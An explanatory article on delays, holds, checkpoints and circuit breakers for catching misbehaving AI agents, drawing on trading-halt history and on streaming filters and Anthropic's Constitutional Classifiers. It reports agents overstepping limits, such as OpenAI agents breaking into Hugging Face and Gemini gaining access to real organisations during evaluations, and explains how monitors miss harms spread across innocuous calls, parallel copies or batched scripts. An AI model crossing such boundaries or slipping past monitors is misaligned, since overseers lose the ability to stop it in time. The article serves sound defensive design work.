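# Built-in delays and checkpoints for catching and stopping AI misbehaviour

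## What a built-in delay does, and when it is long enough

A built-in delay is a pause that designers put between an AI system's decision to act and the action itself. It gives an automated check or a person time to review the decision and stop the action if the decision is bad.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a documentation page for software developers, gives the example of a customer who asks a shop's support program to cancel order 123. The AI model behind the program correctly picks the "cancel_order" tool and fills in the order number. The developer has marked that tool as needing approval, so the software does not run it. It records the request, saves the state of the run and returns both to the shop's own system. The shop then approves or rejects the cancellation, through a member of staff or a rule it has written, and the program continues from where it stopped. The shop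 can store the saved state and decide the next day, and the order stands until it does.

The support program is called an agent, which is an AI model that repeatedly plans, acts through software tools and observes the result. Its request to cancel is a tool call, an action that an agent asks its software to carry out. A monitor is anything that checks the agent's behaviour for signs of trouble, such as a set of fixed rules, a second AI model or a person reading a log. The pause between the decision and its effect is a hold, and the whole time from request to effect is the latency.

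Holds help make an agent what engineers call interruptible, which means that its human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse what it does at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. The approval step therefore sits in the software around the model, because instructions to the model work only as long as the model follows them. Stopping an agent that has deleted a thousand records does not restore them, so somebody still has to return the system to its earlier state, a step called rollback.

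### Five devices

People use "delay" and "pause" for at least five different devices, which behave very differently when no reviewer is at hand.

| Device | What sets it off | What ends it | If nobody looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | Every action | A clock | The action goes ahead |
| Conditional hold | A monitor's flag, or an action on a list | A decision or a timeout | Depends on the timeout rule |
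| Checkpoint | Work reaches a set point | A successful check | Work stays where it is |
| Circuit breaker | A measured quantity crosses a threshold | A timer or a manual reset | Activity has already slowed or stopped |
| Time limit on a run | The run reaches its maximum length | Nothing: someone must start a new run | The run ends anyway |

A fixed delay applies to every action, so nobody has to judge which ones are dangerous. A dangerous action can't avoid the delay by looking harmless, but harmless actions have to wait too. A conditional hold delays only flagged actions, or listed ones such as cancelling an order. Its advantage over a fixed delay depends on the flags being right. The designer must also decide what happens if the reviewer never answers. For agents that do authorised security testing, OpenAI advises developers to "fail closed", which means refusing the action if the review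 times out or becomes unavailable.

A checkpoint has no set length. Work may not continue until it has passed a check, whether that takes a second or a week.

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading after sharp price moves. For agents, AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, guidance for customers of Amazon's cloud service, recommends automatic cutoffs that stop one failure from spreading through the rest of an agent system. Pan, in *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, a blog post for software teams, suggests tripping the breaker on the number of actions, the error rate or the cost of a session. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, a comparison of that year's security incidents involving AI agents, proposes a more elaborate design. A detector continually estimates the probability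 that an agent will soon cross a boundary it has no authority to cross, based on signs such as repeated failure at the task, probing of boundaries, unexpected outside contact and loss of monitoring data. Above a lower threshold, a conditional hold pauses the agent for independent review, and above a higher one, a circuit breaker blocks the action and terminates all related runs.

A time limit works without a monitor. A run that ends after an hour cannot take further steps, but whatever it did in that hour remains, including anything it left running elsewhere.

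A check can either block an action until the check finishes, or run in parallel while the action goes ahead, in which case it can stop only what comes later. OpenAI recommends blocking when the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high, and running in parallel when speed matters more than some wasted work. Suppose a check takes two seconds and cancelling an order takes half a second. If both start together, the check finishes a second and a half after the order has been cancelled, though it may still prevent the next cancellation.

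A blocking check also can't stop actions that don't pass through it. OpenAI says in separate documentation for the same toolkit that its automatic tool checks cover functions the developer has defined, but not the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands or applying changes to files. A developer who wants a pause before a shell command has to use the approval mechanism instead.

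### The timing condition

A delay can prevent harm only if the response is faster than the harm. The response has three parts, which gives a simple condition:

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time to harm

The left-hand side is the response time. The right-hand side, time to harm, runs from the start of the misbehaviour to the first damage that matters. A hold before the damaging action lengthens only the time to harm, so to be useful it has to last longer than the response time minus the original time to harm. If responders need 40 seconds and the agent would otherwise do the damage in 10, the hold has to last more than 30 seconds.

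Raftari uses the term "intervention latency" for the failure of this condition, when an agent reaches an outside target before the alert, the reviewer's decision and the stop mechanism can take effect. The corresponding test compares the shortest observed time to harmful effect with the latency of the alert and the stop, under a realistic workload that includes several runs at once. The shortest time matters because even if the average is ten minutes, one run in fifty might cause harm in 20 seconds. The workload matters because a reviewer who needs a minute for one alert needs an hour for sixty, so a response time measured during a quiet period may be a large underestimate.

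For consequential actions, Raftari also wants the system to pause the agent before it crosses the boundary, because monitoring after the fact comes too late to prevent the crossing. In one of the 2026 incidents, Google told reporters that its Gemini model had stopped in all three cases in which it reached real organisations during a security evaluation, but each time it stopped after it had gained access. Google had published no technical report when Raftari wrote, so few details are available. Raftari also expects responders to get from detection to containment faster with preset stop thresholds and a single incident command than when escalation is left to discretion. The paper offers this as a hypothesis for future experiments and reports no measurements.

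*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a method that safety engineers use for other machines. The method treats any system as a control loop, in which a controller sends commands to a process and a sensor carries information back. If the information arrives late, the controller takes longer to detect a problem, and late commands add to the time needed to stop it. In one of the paper's scenarios, the AI processes information and acts so much faster than the human controller that the human cannot react and has to predict instead, and predictions about a fast and complex AI system may be poor. A built-in delay is an alternative to relying on prediction, because it slows the AI to nearer the human's pace.

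Stopping time is easy to overlook because it begins after someone has made the hard decision to stop the agent. Pan traces how it builds up in an ordinary off switch. The person on call changes a setting in a dashboard, which takes about 0.2 seconds. Copying the setting to regional databases takes another one to three seconds. A cache may go on serving the old value for 30 to 60 seconds, and each server may check for the new value only once a minute. Each of these settings is sensible on its own, but together they can keep the agent running for about two minutes. The figures are Pan's idea of typical settings and do not come from a named system, but the same calculation works with any figures. An agent that makes 50 calls a second to a paid service, at five cents a call, spends $2.50 a second. Two minutes of stopping time therefore cost $300, however quickly somebody noticed the problem.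 Pan recommends timing the switch in regular drills, from the keypress to the last request served.

A delay doesn't help a monitor that lacks the evidence to detect a harm, because waiting gives it more time but no more evidence. For example, a monitor that reads tool calls one by one will practically never detect a harm that lies in a combination of ordinary-looking calls, so no hold is long enough. Time is also wasted if the monitor finishes early. If an automated check returns its verdict in two seconds, the other 58 seconds of a one-minute hold are wasted unless a person uses them.

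### Two worked examples

Suppose an agent completes one step a second, and responders need 30 minutes to notice a problem, agree on what to do and shut the agent down. The agent completes 1,800 steps before it stops. If the software holds each step for nine more seconds, each step takes ten seconds and the agent completes only 180, a reduction of nine-tenths with no change in how fast people respond.

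The benefit of the holds depends on when in the run the harm occurs. If it occurs at step 600, the agent gets there in 10 minutes without holds and 100 minutes with them, so the responders go from being 20 minutes late to 70 minutes early. A much shorter hold would also be enough in this case. At three seconds a step, 600 steps take 30 minutes, so the responders would be in time with any hold that adds more than two seconds to each step. If the harm occurs at step 5, the agent gets there in 50 seconds even with the holds, and the responders are too late either way.

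Parallel work can also undo the gain. Ten slowed copies of the agent together complete 1,800 steps in the half hour, as many as the single fast one. One slowed agent can do as much if it packs ten steps into one, for instance by writing a script. Meanwhile, the delay lengthens a harmless 1,000-step job from 17 minutes to two hours and 47 minutes.

A conditional hold spreads its cost differently. Take a job of 1,000 actions that last two seconds each, 2,000 seconds in all. A monitor flags 5% of the actions, and the software holds each flagged action for a minute. The 50 holds add 3,000 seconds, so the job takes 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes instead of 33. In general, a job of *N* actions of *s* seconds each, with a share *f* of them on hold for *h* seconds, takes

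*N* × (*s* + *f* × *h*) seconds.

The holds touch one action in twenty and still make the job two and a half times as long.

Delaying all 1,000 actions by three seconds each adds 3,000 seconds in total, the same as delaying 50 of them by a minute each. A three-second delay would suit an automated check, but hardly anyone can review an action that quickly. A one-minute delay gives a person some chance to think, but the other 950 actions get no delay.

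Most of the waiting in the conditional case is also spent on harmless actions. Suppose that just one of the 1,000 actions is harmful and that the monitor flags it. The other 49 flags are false alarms and take up 2,940 of the 3,000 seconds, even though the monitor's false positive rate, the share of harmless actions that it flags, is a little under 5%. The formula does not include the monitor's miss rate, the share of harmful actions that it lets through. A job will run fast if the monitor flags almost nothing, so the operator cannot tell from the speed how many harmful actions got through.

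### When a hold pays

A hold is worth having if

expected loss prevented > cost of waiting + cost of false alarms

The left-hand side is the chance that something harmful would happen during the job, times the size of the loss, times the chance that the hold leads to a stop in time. That last chance cannot exceed one minus the miss rate, and it falls further if reviewers are slow or inattentive. Waiting has a downside for every held action. False alarms also take up reviewers' hours, lead them to reject some good work, and make them less attentive after many harmless alerts.

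To illustrate the rule with invented prices, suppose the 50 minutes of waiting in the conditional example cost $50 and reviewers spend another $50 worth of time, nearly all of it on false alarms. If one job in 1,000 would otherwise cause a loss of $1 million, and the hold stops half of those losses, it prevents $500 of expected loss per job at a cost of $100. If the same mistake costs only $10,000 to put right, the hold prevents $5 of expected loss per job and still costs $100. With the $1 million loss, the hold breaks even when one job in 5,000 goes wrong. How often jobs go wrong is usually the least certain number in the calculation, because a new model has little or no record of rare and severe misbehaviour from which to estimate it.

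When nobody can estimate the numbers, people have to rely on cruder guides. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report by authors from universities, companies and civil society groups, names three: the stakes of an agent's actions, their reversibility, and the agent's "affordances" (what its design enables it to do). Transferring money, deleting data and sending messages count as irreversible, while work in a test environment counts as reversible. High stakes and irreversibility increase the loss. Broad affordances, such as a free choice of tools or a memory that persists between sessions, make failures more likely to build up in ways that are hard to notice, which raises both the chance of harm and the miss rate.

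Partnership on AI warns that monitoring agents can cost about as much as running them, which is already expensive, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm its operators or miss critical failures. Raftari proposes that evaluators decide before a run begins which thresholds will trigger a review or a stop, and that they test those thresholds for both the harm from false stops and the risk of missed events.

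### Three assumptions

The timing condition and the cost rule assume that the signal is visible in time, that someone acts on it, and that stopping is safe.

Companies may not be able to see what their agents are doing at the scale on which they now use them. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that regulators and developers agree on the need for real-time monitoring, but that mature infrastructure for it does not yet exist. (Srikumar is also an author of the Partnership on AI report.) Detection can also take far longer than any hold. Raftari recounts that an early prototype of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was involved in a security incident in January 2026. Anthropic's first company-wide review missed the incident because it left out the relevant sessions, and the company did not disclose the incident until 9 September. A delay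 of seconds or hours would not have helped, because nobody looked at the signs of the incident for months.

Someone still has to act on a visible signal. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitoring had picked up a warning sign in the preceding weeks, but the evaluation continued. People can have solid reasons to hesitate. Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who recognise that they should take a system offline but don't, because revenue, a public service or their own reputation depends on it.

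Reviewers can also approve proposals without evaluating them. Raftari calls routinely confirming whatever the agent proposes "nominal approval", and suggests planting forbidden proposals among the real ones to measure how many the reviewers reject. To change an outcome, reviewers need enough time, information and authority, and a hold provides only the time. The sample program in OpenAI's documentation prints a notice that a cancellation requires approval, then approves it on the next line. That is reasonable in a demonstration, but if a shop copied the code unchanged, no one would review its cancellations.

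Whether it is safe to stop an agent depends on what it is doing. An agent moving customer records between databases may have deleted the old copies before it has finished writing the new ones, and stopping it then could do more damage than the fault that prompted the stop. AWS recommends fallbacks that let a system lose some functions instead of failing completely, along with recovery times that teams define and test. A hold can itself be dangerous when it delays a protective action, such as closing a valve or cutting off an intruder, because the harm continues during the review.

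## Trading halts and speed bumps in financial markets

Financial markets probably have a longer record of using deliberate delays than any other automated system. Computers place most of the orders and match buyers with sellers faster than a person could follow, and US exchanges have had rules for halting trading since 1988. Regulators often publish accounts that time market failures to the second, so the timing condition can be compared with real events.

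The rules date from the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6% in a day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) recounts how often the exchanges have revised them. At first, trading halted for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400, which in 1988 meant falls of 12% and 19%. As share prices rose over the following years, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the first threshold to 350 points, but when it first halted trading, on 27 October 1997, the Dow was down only 4.54%. Trading resumed after half an hour, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the second threshold closed the market for the day. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, later found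 little evidence of the shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt. The exchanges have set the thresholds as percentages since 1998.

### How the delays work

The market-wide circuit breaker compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, with its value at the previous day's close. A computer updates the index every second. A 7% fall stops all trading in US shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall stops it for another 15. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. A 20% fall ends trading for the day, whatever the time. During a halt, most exchanges let traders enter and cancel orders but don't execute any. Each share then reopens with an auction that matches the waiting orders at a single price. Fifteen minutes gives people time to read the news, talk to their clients and decide whether to buy at the lower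 price.

A separate mechanism called limit up-limit down covers single shares. The SEC approved it on 31 May 2012 to replace a simpler set of single-share breakers from 2010 (SEC, *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*). *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) describes how it worked at that time. The system sets a band around a share's average price over the last five minutes, and nobody may trade outside it. For larger companies the band was 5% either side for most of the day and 10% in the first 15 minutes. It was wider for small companies and very cheap shares. With a 5% band and an average price of $100, the lower edge is $95. If the cheapest offer to sell then stays at $95 for more than 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses everywhere for at least five minutes. The 15 seconds give other traders' computers time to fill a momentary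 gap in the orders. If no one fills it, the pause gives people at least five minutes to work out what the share is worth.

The stock exchange IEX uses a much shorter, fixed delay of 350 microseconds (millionths of a second), known as a speed bump. Incoming orders pass through a coil of about 38 miles of optical fibre before they reach the computer that matches trades. The coil protects orders whose price IEX adjusts automatically to follow prices on other exchanges. Suppose one of these orders offers to buy at $10.00, and the price elsewhere drops to $9.99. A trader with a very fast connection may see the drop first and try to sell at the old price. The coil delays the trader's order but not IEX's own price adjustments, so IEX has usually lowered the bid before the order arrives. Nobody examines the trader's order. Such a short delay can work because the price adjustment is automatic and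 takes even less time. The SEC approved IEX as an exchange in June 2016 over objections from competitors, who argued that brokers would have to send orders to prices that might have changed before the orders arrived.

### A five-second pause and a 45-minute failure

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, one firm used an automated program to sell about $4 billion of E-mini futures, contracts that follow the S&P 500 and trade on the Chicago exchange group CME. The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an article in the trade publication FOW. All the sellers who wanted to reduce their holdings, rather than trade in and out, sold a net total of about 80,000 contracts, while buyers who wanted to increase theirs bought only about 50,000.

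CME had a safeguard for this kind of fall. Many traders leave stop orders, which sell automatically if the price drops to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next stop order. According to the CFTC, the US futures regulator, CME's system pauses trading when it detects that the waiting stop orders could move the price beyond a set amount. For the E-mini, the pause lasts five seconds, during which traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but none are executed (IFM, 2011).

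The pause lasted five seconds, from 2:45:28 to 2:45:33. According to the joint report by SEC and CFTC staff, quoted by the journalist Drum (2010), selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. Duffy (2010), CME's executive chairman, told the US Senate that the contract reopened at 1056.75 and reached 1097 within three minutes, a rise of nearly 4%. The firm's program was still selling until 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on the original seller stopping.

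It is harder to say how much of the recovery was due to the pause. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with starting the rally, but CME designed it and had an interest in its success. Buyers might have returned at those prices anyway, and we can't observe the same day without the pause. The timing does fit the regulators' explanation that a pause gives people time to reconsider their strategies and algorithms time to reset their parameters, in a passage reproduced by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010). Five seconds is ample for an algorithm but very short for a person, and the regulators' advisory committee warned that it might not be enough after a big news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

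The pause also applied only to futures. Some individual shares fell much further than the index, a few to one cent. The market-wide circuit breaker did not halt trading, because its first threshold was then a 10% fall in the Dow, which dropped about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have caused a halt that afternoon, because that threshold applied only until 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the steepest part of the fall began. The exchanges later lowered the threshold to 7% and extended its hours.

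Two years later, Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because nobody could stop its software. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician installed new trading code on seven of Knight's eight servers in late July 2012 and missed the eighth. When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, the old code on that server began sending orders repeatedly without registering that it had already filled them. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

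Starting at about 8:01 a.m., before the harm began, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the faulty component. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and staff did not generally read them. Senior staff saw the strange positions when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not show position limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then developed the same fault.

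Knight had even set a suitable threshold, a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. The final positions added up to $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million for each second of the 45 minutes. At that average rate, an automatic cutoff at the limit would have triggered within the first second. The market's own halts were a poor substitute because they respond to a share's price, not to one broker's orders. In 37 companies, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10%, but its positions in other shares could grow without such obvious price moves. The SEC fined the firm $12 million, a small fraction of its loss (SEC, 2013).

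### The halts of 2015 and 2020

On the morning of 24 August 2015, the single-share mechanism halted trading 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. The halts especially affected exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which own a basket of assets, often shares, and whose own shares trade on an exchange. Trading paused at least once in 302 of 1,569 ETFs. Gerig and Murphy found that the funds with the largest surges in trading were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and that a sharp drop in the number of waiting orders made a pause five times as likely.

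Another safeguard was part of the cause. On volatile days the New York Stock Exchange opens some shares by hand. By 9:35 that morning it had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, so traders had trouble valuing ETFs that held shares in the others. Manual opening does not explain everything, since a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 also swung wildly, even though Nasdaq opens its shares electronically at 9:30.

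The slow opening also kept the market-wide circuit breaker from triggering, because the S&P 500 index used the previous Friday's closing price for any New York-listed share that had not yet opened there. *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (SEC staff, 2015; summary reprinted by Hedge Fund Alpha) reports that the official index fell 5.2%, while the biggest fund that tracks it fell 7.8% and the current value of the shares that fund held fell 8%. With up-to-date prices, the index would have passed the 7% threshold, and the whole market would have stopped for 15 minutes. Instead, traders had to deal with more than a thousand separate pauses that began and ended at different times.

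In March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, the market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in eight trading days, each time at the 7% threshold.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

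The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. All of the more than 9,000 listed securities stopped trading in time, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Prices were unusually volatile before the halts and settled soon after the reopening auctions. But the group was judging rules that the exchanges had written, and its members were the exchanges and FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, advised by trading and investment firms. The effect of the halts is also hard to judge because they happen only on the worst days, so there are no equally bad days without a halt for comparison.

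*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a stronger method, comparing changes in affected shares with changes in a comparison group. Prices became more volatile just after trading resumed, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Trading volume also rose, particularly purchases of the shares that had fallen most. On balance the paper concludes in favour of the halts, as does research by the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body. The evidence suggests that a halt brings buyers back but makes trading less orderly for a few minutes after it resumes. It does not show that the halts made the market fall less, and on all four days the index fell further afterwards.

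Some trading continued after the halts began. CME did not receive the automatic signal, so it halted its futures by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, even though the call was already open and everyone on it expected a halt. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in those gaps. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began.

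### The magnet effect

The main argument against circuit breakers is that they may cause the falls they are supposed to interrupt. If traders expect a halt when the price falls to a certain level, they have a reason to sell before it gets there. Economists call this the magnet effect because the threshold seems to pull the price towards it.

China's market-wide circuit breaker took effect at the start of January 2016. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when the whole session lasted less than half an hour, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the system that evening. An advisory subcommittee to the SEC later saw some evidence that selling had intensified as prices neared the 7% threshold, and recommended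 that the US raise its own first threshold from 7% to 10%. China's thresholds, like the American ones of 1997, were too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points was enough to close the market for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had to do it at once.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) presents a mathematical model of why even sensible investors would behave this way. In the model, some investors are more optimistic about shares than others and borrow money to buy more of them. While the market is open, these optimists can keep their debt manageable by selling a few shares at a time in response to bad news. Once it closes, they can't sell, and a large enough fall in the shares' value could wipe out everything they own. They therefore have to pay down the debt before the market closes by selling shares to the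 pessimists, who will buy only at a lower price.

Everyone in the model can foresee this. As the price approaches the threshold, even a small piece of bad news makes a closure at the pessimists' lower price more likely, so the price falls further than the news alone would justify. Volatility rises, trading surges and the price becomes more likely to reach the threshold. Market data reported in the paper also fit these predictions. In the model, closing the market hurts investors if they trade mainly to share risks, but can protect them from losses if they trade mainly on mistaken beliefs.

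Other evidence is mixed. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) studied shares in Taiwan, where daily price moves were capped. Prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak. In an analysis filed with the SEC, the consultancy Cornerstone found that buyers and sellers of US shares became scarcer just before a share reached the edge of its price band. They also became scarcer before other large price moves, so traders may have been reacting to the falling price and not to the coming pause.

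The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found no sign of a magnet effect at 7% or 13% in March 2020. It pointed out that the index kept falling after the halts at 7%, that it fell 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%, and that it fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%. This evidence is weak because the magnet effect is a claim about how quickly prices fall as they approach a threshold, and the day's lowest point is a poor measure of that. The index had also fallen by 6% or more on only five days since the single-share mechanism began, and on four of them it went on to 7%, which could be a magnet effect or just a very bad month. The effect is probably real in some designs, especially when the thresholds are close together and the second one closes the market for the day, but nobody has shown that it is large under the current US rules.

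### Trading in batches

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) argues that short delays should be a permanent part of trading. Exchanges normally handle orders one at a time in the order they arrive, so being slightly faster can be very profitable. For example, when the price of E-mini futures moves in Chicago, the price of a New York fund that follows the same index should move too, and the first trader to trade at the fund's old price makes an easy profit. The paper found that the typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and only seven in 2011. The profit per opportunity had hardly changed, although firms had spent heavily on speed, including about $300 million on a faster cable between the two cities.

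Ordinary investors pay for this race. Suppose ten equally fast firms watch a share, and one of them has posted an offer to sell it. When good news arrives, that firm rushes to withdraw its offer while the other nine rush to buy at the old price. The firm has a one in ten chance of withdrawing in time, so it has to charge everyone more to cover its losses when it fails.

The proposed remedy is to collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. The order of arrival within a batch does not matter. A firm that is a tenth of a millisecond faster than its rivals has an advantage only when news arrives in the last tenth of a millisecond of the interval, or 0.1% of the time. Even then, several fast firms would have to compete on price. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), later found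 that races to trade first made up about a fifth of trading in their London data. They estimated that ending these races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%.

Critics reply that waiting also has drawbacks. Du and Zhu show in *What Is the Optimal Trading Frequency in Financial Markets?* (2017) that the best interval depends on how news arrives. Slower trading suits scheduled announcements because more buyers and sellers are there at the same time, but when news can come at any moment, a delay stops people from responding to it. Another objection is that traders who want certainty may go elsewhere if only one exchange uses batches. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had matched orders in batches every few seconds, moved to continuous trading in March 2020. A batch auction also would not protect against a fault like Knight's, since it would execute the mistaken orders a fraction of a second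 later.

### What carries over to AI systems

Some of the lessons apply directly to AI agents. A limit is useful only if it is connected to something that can stop the system, and Knight's $2 million limit was not. The measurement has to be current, or a circuit breaker may fail to trigger during the event it was built for, as happened in August 2015. A stop also has to reach every connected system, which is a problem for the circuit breakers proposed for networks of agents too. The minute that CME needed in March 2020 is a useful benchmark for stopping time, because staff were already on the call and only had to carry out what the rules already required.

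Other conditions that help trading halts work are specific to markets. During a halt, thousands of people with their own money at stake have a reason to study the situation and place new orders. A paused AI agent attracts no such crowd, and the delay goes unused unless its operator has assigned a reviewer. Exchanges can also cancel trades that should not have happened, whereas a company cannot take back a confidential document that an agent has sent to a stranger. Exchanges have had more than 30 years to adjust their thresholds for halting trading, while the AI models behind an agent may change several times a year.

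Market-wide halts differ from AI checkpoints most in their trigger. A market-wide halt depends on a single public number, and everyone can agree when it has fallen 7%. Most AI misbehaviour produces no such number. Operators can count an agent's actions, errors and spending, and a breaker on those counts could catch a runaway program like Knight's because of its sheer volume of orders. But an agent that copies a confidential file may make no more tool calls than one that is doing its job, so somebody has to understand what the calls do to tell the two agents apart.

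## Holding back a chatbot's text while it is checked

A filter on a chatbot's answers has to judge what the text means, often before the answer is complete. The language model behind a chatbot produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, on average about three-quarters of an English word. At each step, the model uses the user's prompt and all the text so far to calculate how likely each possible next token is, then picks one. Most chatbots stream their answers, showing each token as soon as it is produced so that the user can start reading straight away.

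Developers can put a check in any of four places:

- **On the prompt.** The check runs before the answer exists, so it can stop an obviously dangerous request but can only predict what the model would have answered.
- **On a buffer.** The software collects a stretch of text out of the user's sight, checks it and then releases it.
- **On each token.** The check produces a new verdict every time the answer grows by a token.
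- **On the model's activations.** These are the numbers that the model computes internally on the way to each token. The model has to compute them anyway, so a check that reuses them costs very little.

### Buffered and asynchronous filters

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Microsoft's developer guide *Content streaming* describes two ways to filter the models' output. In the default mode, the service collects text in a buffer, filters it, and then either releases it or returns an error, so the user sees the answer arrive in chunks. In the asynchronous mode, the service sends each token immediately while the filter runs in parallel. If the filter detects a violation, the stream stops, but the signal may come up to about 1,000 characters after the offending text.

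In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude", and the service sends roughly 990 characters before the filter identifies them as protected material. Microsoft advises developers to have their own software remove such text from the screen. It also warns that its Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against copyright claims, may not cover material that the filter flags only after the service has sent it.

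Microsoft (2023) at first restricted the asynchronous mode to approved customers because some harmful text might get through, but all customers can now use it. Microsoft recommends buffering, the default, for public chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal programming tools, where speed matters and the software can remove text later. Amazon's cloud service offers the same choice, also with buffering as the default, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). Some developers evidently dislike the wait. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a programming toolkit, passes on users' advice to switch to the asynchronous filter when text from Azure arrives slowly and in big chunks.

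The filter can also fail. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes, without filtering. The response then includes an error message, but the developer's software has to check for it. This approach keeps a chatbot running during a fault but lets it show unchecked text. It is the opposite of the "fail closed" rule that OpenAI recommends for security-testing agents.

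### Two seconds of waiting or 50 tokens of exposure

Two simple formulas describe the trade-off:

wait for the first text = buffer size ÷ speed + checking time

text shown before a stop = speed × lag of the check

If a model produces 50 tokens a second, a 100-token buffer delays the first text by two seconds, plus the time for the check. The model keeps producing text while the filter works, so the delay does not build up over a long answer as long as each check finishes before the next buffer is full. A 1,000-token answer takes 20 seconds to produce, and its last words arrive late only by the length of one check. Holding back the whole answer would leave the user with a blank screen for those 20 seconds.

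Checking the text in parallel avoids the wait, but at 50 tokens per second, a check that lags by one second lets 50 tokens, or about 37 words, reach the user before the output stops. Azure's limit of 1,000 characters is about 250 tokens, or a lag of five seconds at that rate.

How much those 50 tokens matter depends on who receives them. People read about four words a second, so if the software deletes the text after one second, most users will have read only a few words. But someone who wants the text can record it as it appears, which makes deletion useless. A parallel check with quick deletion is therefore better at sparing people upsetting text than at keeping dangerous instructions from someone looking for them.

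### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic addresses the second problem with Constitutional Classifiers, AI models that screen conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed. The rules allow college chemistry homework, for instance, but not making chemical weapons.

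The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier to check prompts and another to check the answer as it streamed. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this system cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

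*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt the system in three steps. The first step was a single "exchange classifier" that scores the answer together with the question, in batches of tokens, because an answer can look harmless without the question. This was harder to defeat but took 50% more compute to run. In the second step, a model that needs less compute screens everything and passes about 10% of the traffic to a stronger one. Because a flag from the first model triggers a second check rather than a refusal, that model can use a low threshold for flagging without annoying users.

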